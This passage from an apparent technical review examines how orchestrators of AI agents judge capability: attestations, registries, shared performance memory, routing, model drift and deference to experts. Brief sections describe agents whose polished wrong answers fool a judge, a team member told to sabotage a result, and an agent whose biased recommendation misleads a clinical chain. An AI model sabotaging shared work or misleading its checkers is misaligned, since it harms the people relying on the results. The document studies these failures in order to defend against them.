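One objection is that the client now has to trust the tester instead of the publisher. The tester may be careless, or the publisher may have paid for a good result. Mittal acknowledges this risk, noting that attackers have compromised certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites.

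Mittal's main answer is that clients shouldn't have to take the tester's word. An attestation should identify a public test and include a signed transcript, so anyone can run the test again. Suppose a dishonest tester reports that B got 38 of 40 long contracts right. A client could rerun ten of them and check B's results against the published answers. B would probably get five or six right, whereas an agent that deserved the attestation would get nine or ten. A single changed result would not prove fraud, since a language model can give different answers to the same request.

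Mittal would also publish attestations in a log that allows additions but no deletions. This follows Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets people discover certificates an authority should not have issued. The log would be more useful if testers also had to register each test before running it. Otherwise a publisher could commission several tests and publish only the best result. C has about a 5% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 contracts right in one test, but about a 42% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate tests.

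The tester can also post a bond, which is money that goes to a harmed client if a rerun shows that the result was inflated. This deters fraud only if the bond multiplied by the chance of getting caught is larger than the bribe the publisher would pay for a false result. If the chance is one in five, the bond has to be more than five times the bribe.

Finally, clients can compare a tester's figures with their own results and stop trusting a tester whose agents keep doing worse than promised. Mittal argues that a corrupt tester therefore can't break the network, because clients can always go back to testing agents themselves. That is true in the long run, but it doesn't help a client who has already relied on a false attestation. Mittal accepts that collusion between a publisher and a tester is profitable until clients have gathered enough results. In contract review that could take years,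 because a missed clause may cause no trouble until there is a dispute.

Reruns and logs also don't reveal a poor choice of test. An honest tester could run B on the publisher's forty short contracts and sign a score of 38 out of 40. Every rerun would confirm that score, even though B gets only 55% of long contracts right. An orchestrator therefore has to check which tasks an attestation covers, as well as who signed it.

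Making a test repeatable also conflicts with keeping it secret. Other people can rerun a test only if they can see it, but then publishers can train on it. Mittal concedes that when a test is private, the client must again trust the tester's word. A tester could keep the contracts secret until the test is over, then publish them with the answers and write new ones for the next round. This would solve both problems, but a lawyer would have to supply new answers for each round.

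Attestations can also cover work that an agent delegates. If agent A hires another agent to resolve cross-references, Tomašev and colleagues would have the orchestrator check A's own work and then check a signed attestation for the subcontractor's part. The attestation shows whether A verified the work it received. A remains responsible for the whole review, and a longer chain of subcontractors needs a check at each handoff.

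### Registries that test agents before listing them

A registry can also refuse to list an agent until it passes a test, so that orchestrators can't find the ones that fail. Kang and Wang (2026) describe a registry like this, built on Amazon's cloud platform, in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*. A new agent starts as a draft, which other agents can't find. To move on, it has to meet minimum scores, including 0.90 for correctness, 0.80 for faithfulness to its sources and 0.70 for helpfulness. It must also respond within 15 seconds and produce harmful output in no more than 5% of cases. It then has to keep meeting these standards in further evaluations, and a person has to approve it before it appears in searches. In the trial, the registry retested any agent that had gone seven days without an evaluation.

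Kang and Wang tried this with six agents that answer human resources questions. They estimate that weekly evaluation costs about $2.10 per agent per month, because a language model does the grading at roughly one cent per score. That is far less than the $84 the most expensive agent cost for 10,000 requests.

One reason for the low cost is that each evaluation used only five prompts. If a grader marks each answer as right or wrong, an agent has to get all five right to score at least 0.90. The chance of this depends on the agent's true success rate:

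| Agent | True success rate | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| An agent as good as B claims to be | 0.95 | 77% |
| A | 0.88 | 53% |
| C | 0.72 | 19% |
| B | 0.55 | 5% |

A five-prompt test would usually keep B out, but it would also reject almost a quarter of agents with a true rate of 0.95 and accept C about one time in five. Grading a 94-prompt test would cost about $39 per month, which is still affordable for a busy agent. For contract review, the registry would also have to pay a lawyer to prepare the answers.

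Kang and Wang's results also show that a registry has to enforce its own rules. One agent scored 0.80 for correctness, below the minimum of 0.90, but the results list it as having passed. It still didn't reach the public listing, because its underlying model did badly in a separate test, scoring 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but only 0.22 in longer conversations. Testing only single questions would have missed this weakness, just as testing only short contracts would miss B's.

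Kang and Wang's registry covers agents that one organisation controls. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes verification for an open market, where agents, tools and services come from many creators. The system tests the claimed capabilities and security of each one and records proof of the result on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This protects the result from later changes but does not ensure that the test was relevant or hard enough.

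A listing that shows only whether an agent passed leaves out information the orchestrator needs. With enough test contracts, a registry that required a score of 0.65 would usually exclude B and list both A and C. The orchestrator would then need their scores to choose A over C. Kang and Wang's registry keeps the scores and the date of the last evaluation in each agent's record.

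## Learning from results: shared memory of who does what well

A test shows how well an agent did on the day it was tested. Each review that A, B or C later completes for a client adds evidence about its ability, if somebody finds out whether the review was right and records the result. Human teams learn which members do what well without registries or formal tests.

### Transactive memory in human teams

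In a much-cited experiment reported in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang and colleagues (1995) taught people to assemble a transistor radio, some in groups and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in groups of three, first to recall the procedure and then to build a radio. People trained in groups kept the same partners, while those trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers used videotapes of the groups to compare several cognitive and social explanations, and concluded that the advantage came mainly from transactive memory, a group's shared knowledge of which member knows or does what.

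*Transactive Memory Systems* (Lewis and Herndon, 2011) describes how this memory forms. Members start with a rough idea of who knows what and use it to decide whom to ask and whom to tell. They correct it with each exchange. *Knowledge and performance in knowledge-worker teams* (Lewis, 2004), a study of 64 consulting teams of MBA students, found that familiarity and frequent communication help. Before members have any evidence, they guess, and an orchestrator that has only agent cards is in a similar position. In one study that Lewis and Herndon cite, people inferred what their partners knew from gender stereotypes, which affected how they divided the work.

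Researchers can seldom observe a team's transactive memory directly, so many use a 15-item questionnaire from Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*. Lewis tested it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 MBA consulting teams and 27 teams from technology companies. It has three measures:

- **Specialization:** members have different knowledge.
- **Credibility:** members rely on each other's knowledge.
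- **Coordination:** members combine their knowledge smoothly.

Lewis and Herndon warn that these are signs of transactive memory rather than parts of it, and that none is strong evidence alone. A team could coordinate smoothly just because a manager directs every step. Credibility also differs from accuracy, since a team can trust a member who is wrong. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003), a study of established work groups, measured how accurate members' beliefs about each other were separately from how much members agreed. For example, three orchestrators that had all read the same inaccurate card for B could agree about B and all be wrong.

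Keeping such knowledge current takes effort. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) argues that transactive memory hasn't spread beyond small, stable teams mainly because people get busy, stop updating the directory and eventually abandon it. Software can remove this effort by updating a record after every task, but it may still record something false.

### Agent profiles in LLMA-Mem

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMA-Mem, a memory for teams of language-model agents. It stores an account of each past task and periodically turns the lessons from successful ones into reusable procedures. Its transactive part has two kinds of entry. An agent profile lists the agent's specialities, its estimated skill at each type of task, its history with other agents and its overall success rate. A team pattern records which types of task suit a particular combination of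 agents. The system uses both when it divides up a job.

After each task, the system recalculates the agent's success rate:

success rate = successes / total tasks

It also uses the run's log to update the specialities and team statistics. A coding or research task counts as a success if it scores at least 0.60, averaged from one mark for the result and another for how well the agents communicated and planned.

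Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem with four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. They compared running average scores over the whole sequence. LLMA-Mem beat a team without memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and in eight of those it also beat two other memory designs. The gains over no memory were mostly small, averaging about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and the largest was 5.9.

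In the main tests, each agent kept a private memory. In a separate coding test with one model, agents that shared one memory scored slightly lower than agents with private memories (48.6 against 49.4). Wu and colleagues suggest that agents in different roles retrieved lessons that didn't suit them, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

No experiment removed the profiles and team patterns while keeping the rest of the memory, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recording who does what well rather than how to do the tasks. A record of methods can be useful without any profiles. In Kim, He and colleagues (2026), *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, agents share logs of completed tasks, and other agents that retrieved these logs got better results in fewer steps.

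### Descriptions rewritten from completed tasks

According to *FlyRoute* (Li, Zhou and Wu, 2026), developers rarely update an agent's description after registering it. The paper's system, also called FlyRoute, starts with a short text from the developer and five sample questions, then rewrites the description based on the agent's work.

When an agent answers a question, a language model scores the answer from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the question and answer go into the agent's store of successes. After every 20 new successes, the model rewrites the agent's description using the developer's text, the previous version and up to 30 recent successes. It is instructed to follow the newest evidence where these conflict. To route a new question, the model reads all the descriptions, along with similar questions that each agent has answered successfully.

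Li, Zhou and Wu of Huawei tested this on real developer-support questions. Four agents covered cloud services, AI accelerators, server hardware and a mobile operating system. The table shows how often the router chose the right agent for 1,298 test questions.

| Information available to the router | Right agent |
|---|---|
| Developers' descriptions only | 72.6% |
| Descriptions and five sample questions per agent | 78.0% |
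| The same, plus 500 training questions | 84.1% |
| The same, plus all 7,211 training questions | 89.8% |

The rewritten descriptions contributed little to this gain. The final figure was still 89.3% without them, so most of the gain came from the stored questions.

The "right agent" here is the one that matched the question's label, whether or not it answered correctly. The experiment therefore shows that FlyRoute can learn which subject belongs to which agent. Choosing among A, B and C is a different problem because all three review contracts.

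FlyRoute also stores only successes. Suppose B has reviewed 200 contracts and got 110 right, while A has reviewed 20 and got 18 right. FlyRoute would hold about six times as many examples for B as for A, and no record of B's 90 failures. To compare success rates, an orchestrator has to record the failures too.

### Routers trained on past results

A router can also learn from a table of past tasks that shows which models succeeded on each. For a new task, it estimates each model's chance of success and picks the model with the highest. One of the simplest versions, called nearest neighbours, finds the most similar past tasks and picks the model that did best on them.

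Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routers using 33 models and 21 datasets. One part of the benchmark covers 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its average scores:

| How the system chooses a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| The same model for everything (the best one) | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
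| The best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that gets the question right, if there is one | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement over choosing a model at random comes from finding the best single model. The best router scores about four points higher than that model, slightly less than the gain from picking the best model for each dataset. When choosing among the larger models, the best router was about 4% more accurate than always using GPT-5. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

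More sophisticated training doesn't seem to help much. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and a nearest-neighbour router came second overall. Even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below perfect routing. Together, about 13 times as much training data, a larger text encoder and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

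Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general. Routers tend to fail on questions that only a few models can answer, and these failures account for 53% to 81% of the gap between routers and a perfect chooser. On one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained when the researchers counted a model as right only if most of its ten answers were right. Without that rule, a perfect chooser gets credit for every lucky guess, which could inflate the gap.

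An orchestrator with a good record of success rates by type of task may therefore get most of the available benefit without training a router. It also has less information than these routers, because the benchmarks include every model's answer to every question. An orchestrator that gives a contract to agent A doesn't find out how B or C would have done.

### Combining a claim with results

A new agent has a claim but no results. The orchestrator can treat the claim as if it were a number of past tasks, then add real results as they arrive:

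estimate = (w × claim + successes) / (w + tasks)

Here w is the number of tasks that the claim counts as. Suppose each agent has reviewed 20 long contracts for the orchestrator.

| Agent | Claim | Correct reviews | Estimate if the claim counts as 20 tasks | Estimate if it counts as 2 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.95 | 11 of 20 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.70 | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

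For B, counting the claim as 20 tasks gives (19 + 11) / 40 = 0.75. Counting it as two tasks gives (1.9 + 11) / 22, or about 0.59, which is close to B's true rate of 0.55. When the claim counts as 20 tasks, B stays ahead of C, and at its true rate B would fall behind after about 34 contracts.

A claim's weight should depend on how reliable such claims have been. An attested result on 40 similar contracts could reasonably count as 40 tasks, while an unchecked number on a card from an unknown publisher should count as very few.

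The highest estimate is also likely to be too high. Suppose ten agents are all as good as C, with a true rate of 0.72, and each reviews 20 contracts. The best of the ten records will, on average, show a rate of about 0.87, purely by luck. This bias is called the optimizer's curse, and *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for it when estimating how much perfect routing could achieve. An orchestrator can reduce the bias by starting each agent's estimate at the average rate of similar agents instead of the rate the agent claims.

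### Agents that never get the work

Suppose the orchestrator gives each agent's claim the same weight as 20 observed tasks and always picks the agent with the highest estimate. B gets the first contracts because it claims 0.95. After a few, B's estimate drops below A's, and A gets the work from then on. C never receives a contract, so its estimate would stay at 0.70 even if its publisher made it better than A.

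When a publisher overstates an agent's abilities, by contrast, the agent is given work and its results expose the overclaim. Publishers have another reason to overclaim, since an agent with a modest claim may never get a trial.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means giving some work to agents that don't currently look best. If the orchestrator sent one contract in ten to B or C at random, its success rate would fall from 88% to about 85.5%, but it would find out whether either had improved.

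FlyRoute explores in a different way during training. It sends a question to the agent that looks best and to as many as two others, so exploration costs extra answers but doesn't replace the best agent's answer. It chooses the extra agents by a score:

exploration score = U × R × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − R))

R measures how closely the question matches the agent's past successes, on a scale from 0 to 1. U is 1 / (1 + √successes), so it falls from 0.33 for an agent with four stored successes to 0.09 for one with 100. The last factor slightly favours questions that differ from those the agent has already answered.

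After 500 training questions, the router chose the right agent 84.1% of the time with this method and 81.1% without exploration. By the end of training, the difference had shrunk to 1.3 points. However, U depends only on successes, so an agent with a hundred failures and no successes looks as untested as a new one.

### Easy tasks, joint work and mistaken judges

A record can mislead even if every agent gets plenty of work. Suppose B gets 95% of short contracts right, as its publisher's tests suggest, and has reviewed 90 short contracts and 10 long ones. Its expected record is 91 correct out of 100. If A has reviewed 100 long contracts, its expected record is 88, and B looks better only because most of its contracts were short.

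Keeping a separate success rate for each type of task, as LLMA-Mem's profiles do, largely solves this, but each rate is then based on fewer results. An agent with 100 reviews spread evenly over ten types has only ten of each, and nine correct out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 0.60 to 0.98.

Joint work makes it harder to assign credit. Suppose A and C each handle half of a contract and the review succeeds only if both halves are right. If their errors are independent, the pair succeeds on 0.88 × 0.72, or about 63%, of contracts. A system that credits both with the team's result will record 0.63 for each. If A works with B instead, both will get 0.48. LLMA-Mem seems vulnerable to this problem because it judges success in its coding and research tasks by a score for the whole team.

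One solution is to vary the teams and compare their results. Another is to check each step separately. *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system for robots, where each step of a task has its own conditions for success and an agent's report that it has finished doesn't count as proof.

Checking each step still requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. If a judge accepts a share t of correct reviews and a share f of wrong ones, an agent with true success rate p will have a recorded rate of:

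recorded rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct reviews and 40% of wrong ones. A's recorded rate is then 0.88 and B's is 0.70, so the gap shrinks from 33 points to 18. A still ranks above B as long as the judge treats both agents alike. But if B writes such polished reviews that the judge accepts 80% of its wrong ones, B's recorded rate rises to 0.88, the same as A's. More results would not fix this, because the judge would have the same bias on every new one.

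FlyRoute's judge is the same small model that does the routing, Qwen3-8B. It can judge whether an answer is specific and on topic, but it has no answer key to check the answer against. Even so, removing it lowered the final routing accuracy by 1.4 points. For contract review, an orchestrator could have a lawyer recheck a random sample of each agent's accepted reviews and estimate f separately for each agent. As another safeguard, Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the planner's own conclusion that a step succeeded from the component that verifies the step.

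### Drift and replaced models

All these estimates assume that the agent stays the same. If a publisher replaces the model behind it without announcing the change, the record still describes the old agent.

Human teams have a similar problem when a member leaves. In a laboratory study that Lewis and Herndon describe, groups learned an assembly task together and then had one member replaced. They kept relying on their old division of knowledge, and their performance suffered. When the researchers coached groups to pause and think about who now knew what, the problem disappeared, and these groups did better than groups that had kept all their members.

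A long record makes drift harder to see. Suppose A has got 176 of 200 contracts right when its publisher switches to a cheaper model, and its true rate falls from 0.88 to 0.55. If the orchestrator gives all results equal weight, A's estimate will stay above C's true rate of 0.72 for about another 188 contracts. If each earlier result instead loses 5% of its weight whenever a new one arrives, the estimate will fall below 0.72 after about 13. But this also makes the estimate noisier. Even if A never changed, its estimate would typically be about five percentage points too high or too low.

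When a publisher does announce a change, the orchestrator can act on it at once. In the system by Wang and colleagues, each capability card has a version, and the software that prepares information for decisions rejects expired or replaced records. An orchestrator can also keep the old results but give them less weight. For example, it could treat A's 176 out of 200 as a claim of 0.88 with the weight of ten tasks. The estimate would then fall below 0.72 after about ten contracts with the new model.

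An expiry date gives some protection against changes the publisher doesn't announce. If the orchestrator retests every agent every thirty days, as Mittal's descriptor would require, a change at a random time would go unnoticed for about fifteen days on average, assuming the next test catches it.

That test could use 20 contracts with known answers and raise an alarm if A gets 14 or fewer right. It would catch a fall in A's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.55 about 94% of the time, and give a false alarm about 3% of the time if A hadn't changed. But it would catch a fall to 0.80 only about 20% of the time.

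A less expensive check is to send the agent the same short questions every day and compare its answers with earlier ones. This needs no lawyer, but the orchestrator would have to ask each question several times, because a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. A clear shift would suggest that the publisher had changed something, but the orchestrator would still have to run the full test to find out whether the agent had become better or worse at reviewing contracts.

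There is little evidence on how accurate learned records remain after such changes. Li, Zhou and Wu designed FlyRoute partly for agents that change, but they acknowledge that the agents in their experiment stayed largely the same. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether entries in LLMA-Mem became outdated. A direct test would replace the model behind one agent partway through a series of tasks and count how many tasks the system gave that agent before adjusting its assignments.

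## Assigning the task and acting on the record

Once the orchestrator has an estimate of each agent's success rate, it needs to know what a right or wrong review is worth. Suppose a correct review gains the company 100 and a wrong one costs it 200, because the company signs a contract with a harmful clause. An agent with success rate p is then worth, on average:

value = 100 × p − 200 × (1 − p) = 300 × p − 200

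This is positive only if p is above two thirds. At their true rates, A is worth 64 per contract, C 16 and B −35. An orchestrator that believed B's claim of 0.95 would expect to gain 85 per contract but would lose 35.

Running costs raise the threshold. In the auction example, reviews by A, B and C cost 15%, 5% and 10% of the value of a correct review. The orchestrator can also ask a person, or assign no one and leave the contract unsigned, which is worth 0. Suppose a lawyer gets 98% of contracts right and costs 50.

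| Who reviews the contract | Success rate | Cost | Average value if a failure costs 200 | Average value if a failure costs 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 15 | 49 | 25 |
| B | 0.55 | 5 | −40 | −130 |
| C | 0.72 | 10 | 6 | −50 |
| A lawyer | 0.98 | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| No one | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is slightly better value than the lawyer when a failure costs 200, but the lawyer is better value when it costs 400. If A and the lawyer are both busy, C is worth using when a failure costs 200, but no one is worth using when it costs 400. An orchestrator that only ranked the agents would give C the contract in both cases.

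The value changes linearly with p, so the decision depends on the average estimate and not on how uncertain it is. C's 14 correct reviews out of 20 are consistent with a true rate above or below two thirds, but at an estimate of 0.70, C is worth 10 before costs. Bias in the estimate does more harm than uncertainty. For example, if the orchestrator gives B's claim the weight of 20 past tasks, it values B at 25 instead of −35 and picks B over C whenever A is busy.

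### When a second agent's check pays

The orchestrator could have a second agent check each review and discard the ones it rejects. Suppose the checker accepts 95% of correct reviews and 40% of wrong ones. Discarding a wrong review saves 200 and discarding a correct one forfeits 100, so the check adds:

value of the check = 200 × (1 − p) × 0.60 − 100 × p × 0.05

This comes to 10 for A, 30 for C and 51 for B. If the check costs 10, it only breaks even for A but is worthwhile for C and B. An unchecked review by A is still worth more after all costs (49) than a checked review by C (26) or B (1).

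How much a check helps also depends on which model does it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. They measured the benefit of a check as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the solver's accuracy. By that measure, the check above adds about 6.6 points to A's 88%. The benefit was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. An orchestrator should therefore prefer a checker from a different family than the solver's, but A2A cards have no field for the underlying model, and two agents from different publishers may run on the same one.

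Instead of discarding a disputed review, the orchestrator could send the objection back to A and let A reconsider. This is riskier, because A may abandon a correct answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derive a condition for yes-or-no questions. If an agent is right at first with probability a, reconsidering helps only if:

(rate of changing wrong answers) / (rate of changing right answers) > a / (1 − a)

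The ratio has to be above 7.3 for A but only about 1.2 for B, because A has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

Tang and Lin tested five models on 1,989 questions, 800 of them about contracts. After each answer, another assistant stated the opposite without giving a reason. When the prompt described that assistant as a specialist, the accuracy of all five models fell, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In a related test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its wrong answers but abandoned 28% of its right ones. Because 92% of its answers had been right at first, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points overall.

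The second assistant in these tests disagreed every time, so its objections gave no information about whether the first answer was right. A checker that objects mainly to wrong reviews would do less damage. The models also responded to statements about reliability. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. An orchestrator could therefore pass on the checker's record along with the objection. But fewer changes are an improvement only if the agent still corrects its mistakes.

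### Errors along a chain of delegations

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. Mittal describes a contract review in which one agent extracts the obligations, a second summarises the clauses and a third resolves the cross-references. If each step is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right in:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 61% of cases

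Under the values above, an agent with a success rate of 85% is worth 55, but this chain is worth about −16. The chain would be worth using only if each of its three steps succeeded more than about 87% of the time. If a check after each step caught and repaired half of the errors, the chain's success rate would rise to 79% and its value to about 37, minus the cost of the three checks.

The 61% depends on how the agents' errors overlap. The chain succeeds 85% of the time if all three agents fail on the same contracts, but only 55% if no two fail on the same contract. An orchestrator that knows only the three success rates can't tell where in this range the chain's success rate falls.

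Before splitting a task, the orchestrator should consider whether one agent could do all of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same computing budget for each. On financial analysis, an orchestrated team scored 0.63 on average, compared with 0.35 for a single agent, because its members could research filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in Minecraft, the same kind of team scored only 0.28, while a single agent scored 0.57. The team used separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although only the crafting needed an agent.

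Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams performed about the same as a single agent. The researchers estimate that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but their model explained less than half of the variation in performance. The threshold is a reason to be cautious about splitting a contract that A can review alone, but it isn't a firm rule.

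### Agents that fail on the same contracts

Overlapping failures help a chain, but they reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose three agents as good as A each review a contract and the orchestrator follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 96% of the time. If instead 10% of contracts contain something that makes all three fail, and their other errors are independent, each agent can still be right 88% of the time, but the majority is right only about 90% of the time. In that case, the two extra reviews cost 30 and add about 6 in value.

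A general formula appears in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026). If N agents are each right with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' results is ρ, the share of them that is right has variance:

[p × (1 − p) / N] × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

By this measure, N agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent agents. At a correlation of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred to slightly less than two.

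Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing another publisher's agent therefore only partly solves this problem.

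The best evidence from law is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models didn't have, and an orchestrator could fix such shared errors by supplying it.

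A capability record should therefore show which contracts an agent got wrong, as well as how many. The orchestrator can then see whether C tends to succeed where A fails. If so, C may be a better second reviewer than another agent with the same success rate and weaknesses as A. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) makes this case for groups of models, and treats each model's errors as partly due to a hidden factor shared by all the models.

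### Teams that know who the expert is

An orchestrator can act on a correct record by sending the contract to A. A group of agents discussing the contract may know A is the best reviewer and still not follow A's judgement. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this with teams of four models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Each model answered alone, then the team discussed the problem for four rounds, and the majority of the members' final answers became the team's answer.

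The first set of tasks came from research on human teams. In two of them, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the third, it ranked four candidates for student president. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking. In one condition, they didn't tell the team which model was the expert. In another, they identified the expert, told the others to start from its complete ranking, and warned them against compromising or averaging.

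The table shows the average error, which is the total number of places by which items were out of position.

| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference on the survival tasks, and the teams still did much worse than the expert alone. Teams in which all four members had the expert's information did about as well as a single expert, so discussion wasn't harmful in itself. The paper cites earlier studies in which human teams usually matched their expert once they knew who it was.

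The transcripts suggest that the teams averaged the expert's view with everyone else's. In one moon discussion, the expert said a heating unit should stay low on the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert had a point, then proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise. On the moon and president tasks, teams that compromised more often fell further behind their expert (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams that more often deferred to the expert did better. The sea task showed no significant relationship. These correlations come from about 30 conversations per task and don't prove that compromise caused the errors. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert on all three tasks.

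### Identifying expertise or using it

Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is using expertise rather than identifying it. Telling the team who the expert is improves its results, and the researchers attribute that improvement to identification and the remaining gap to a failure to use the expert's knowledge. This fits the survival tasks well, since almost the whole gap remained after the team was told.

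It fits their second set of tasks less well. In these, teams of four different models answered 100 questions from each of five AI benchmarks. The expert could change with each question, because the researchers gave that role to a model that had answered the question correctly, if there was one. They compared the teams with an ideal team that always follows the expert.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Ideal | Gain from naming | Remaining gap |
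|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 0 | 5.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78.0% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 7 | 5.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 9 | 2.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.0% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 8 | 11.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% | 12 | 4.0 |

Naming the expert raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five benchmarks. On three of them, this gain was larger than the remaining gap, so by the paper's division, identifying the expert was the bigger obstacle. The comparison is rough because each benchmark had only 100 questions, which gives each accuracy score a margin of error of up to ten points.

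The paper's headline figures also overstate the failure to use expertise. The paper reports that teams fell short of the ideal by 6.3% to 41.1%, and its conclusion applies these figures to teams that knew who the expert was, but they come from teams that didn't know. For teams that did, the shortfall was 3.7% to 24.2%.

No real orchestrator can reach this ideal, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify the expert for each question. Even a weak model that guessed correctly counted as an expert. A capability record can show that agent A is usually better at long contracts, but not that agent C is right about a particular one. The best single model is a fairer target, and teams that didn't know which member was the expert came within two points of it on every benchmark except MATH-500.

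### Discussion or direct assignment

Even so, the results favour direct assignment over discussion. An orchestrator that sent every question to the best single model would have done slightly better than the uninformed teams on four benchmarks and 10.5 points better on MATH-500. One that picked the right expert for each question could have reached the ideal without discussion. Direct assignment also takes only one answer per question, while a team of four that discusses a question for four rounds produces at least 24 messages.

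Stricter instructions can narrow the gap, but they leave the agents little to discuss. When Pappu and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompt for the moon task, the average error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. In the improved prompt, the other agents were told that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly.

Discussion may be more useful when several agents each hold part of the information. In a version of the president task, each agent was the expert on one candidate. When the experts were named, the teams' average error was 3.8, compared with 2.6 for a single agent with all the information. Where confidentiality allows, an orchestrator could therefore collect the facts from several agents and give them to one agent to decide.

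### Deferring to a false record

Averaging may also protect a team from sabotage. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. The teams did only slightly worse than usual, perhaps because the other members outweighed the saboteur. But the researchers ran each version only three times, and none of these teams had an expert. The test also doesn't show what happens when a team believes that the saboteur is the expert, as it might if the record were false.

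Other experiments suggest that this could be serious. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of five agents making a clinical decision, in which the third gave a biased recommendation. When the prompts emphasized that agent's experience, the later agents responded so differently that the system went from making no errors to always being wrong, even though the prompts warned that authorities can be mistaken.

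A group also does not protect against errors that most of its members share. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 16% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 63% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Labelling one peer as a leader also moved the models toward that peer's answer, whether or not it was right, but the effect was smaller.

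The choice between the record and the group therefore depends on how likely the record is to be right. Suppose the orchestrator can either give the contract to the agent with the best record or have A, B and C review it separately and follow the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 82% of the time. Choosing A from a correct record improves on the vote by 6 percentage points, while choosing B from a false record does 27 points worse. The orchestrator should therefore follow the record only if it is at least 81% sure that the record is correct. If the three agents' failures overlap as much as their success rates allow, the vote is right only 72% of the time, and the orchestrator needs to be only about 52% sure.
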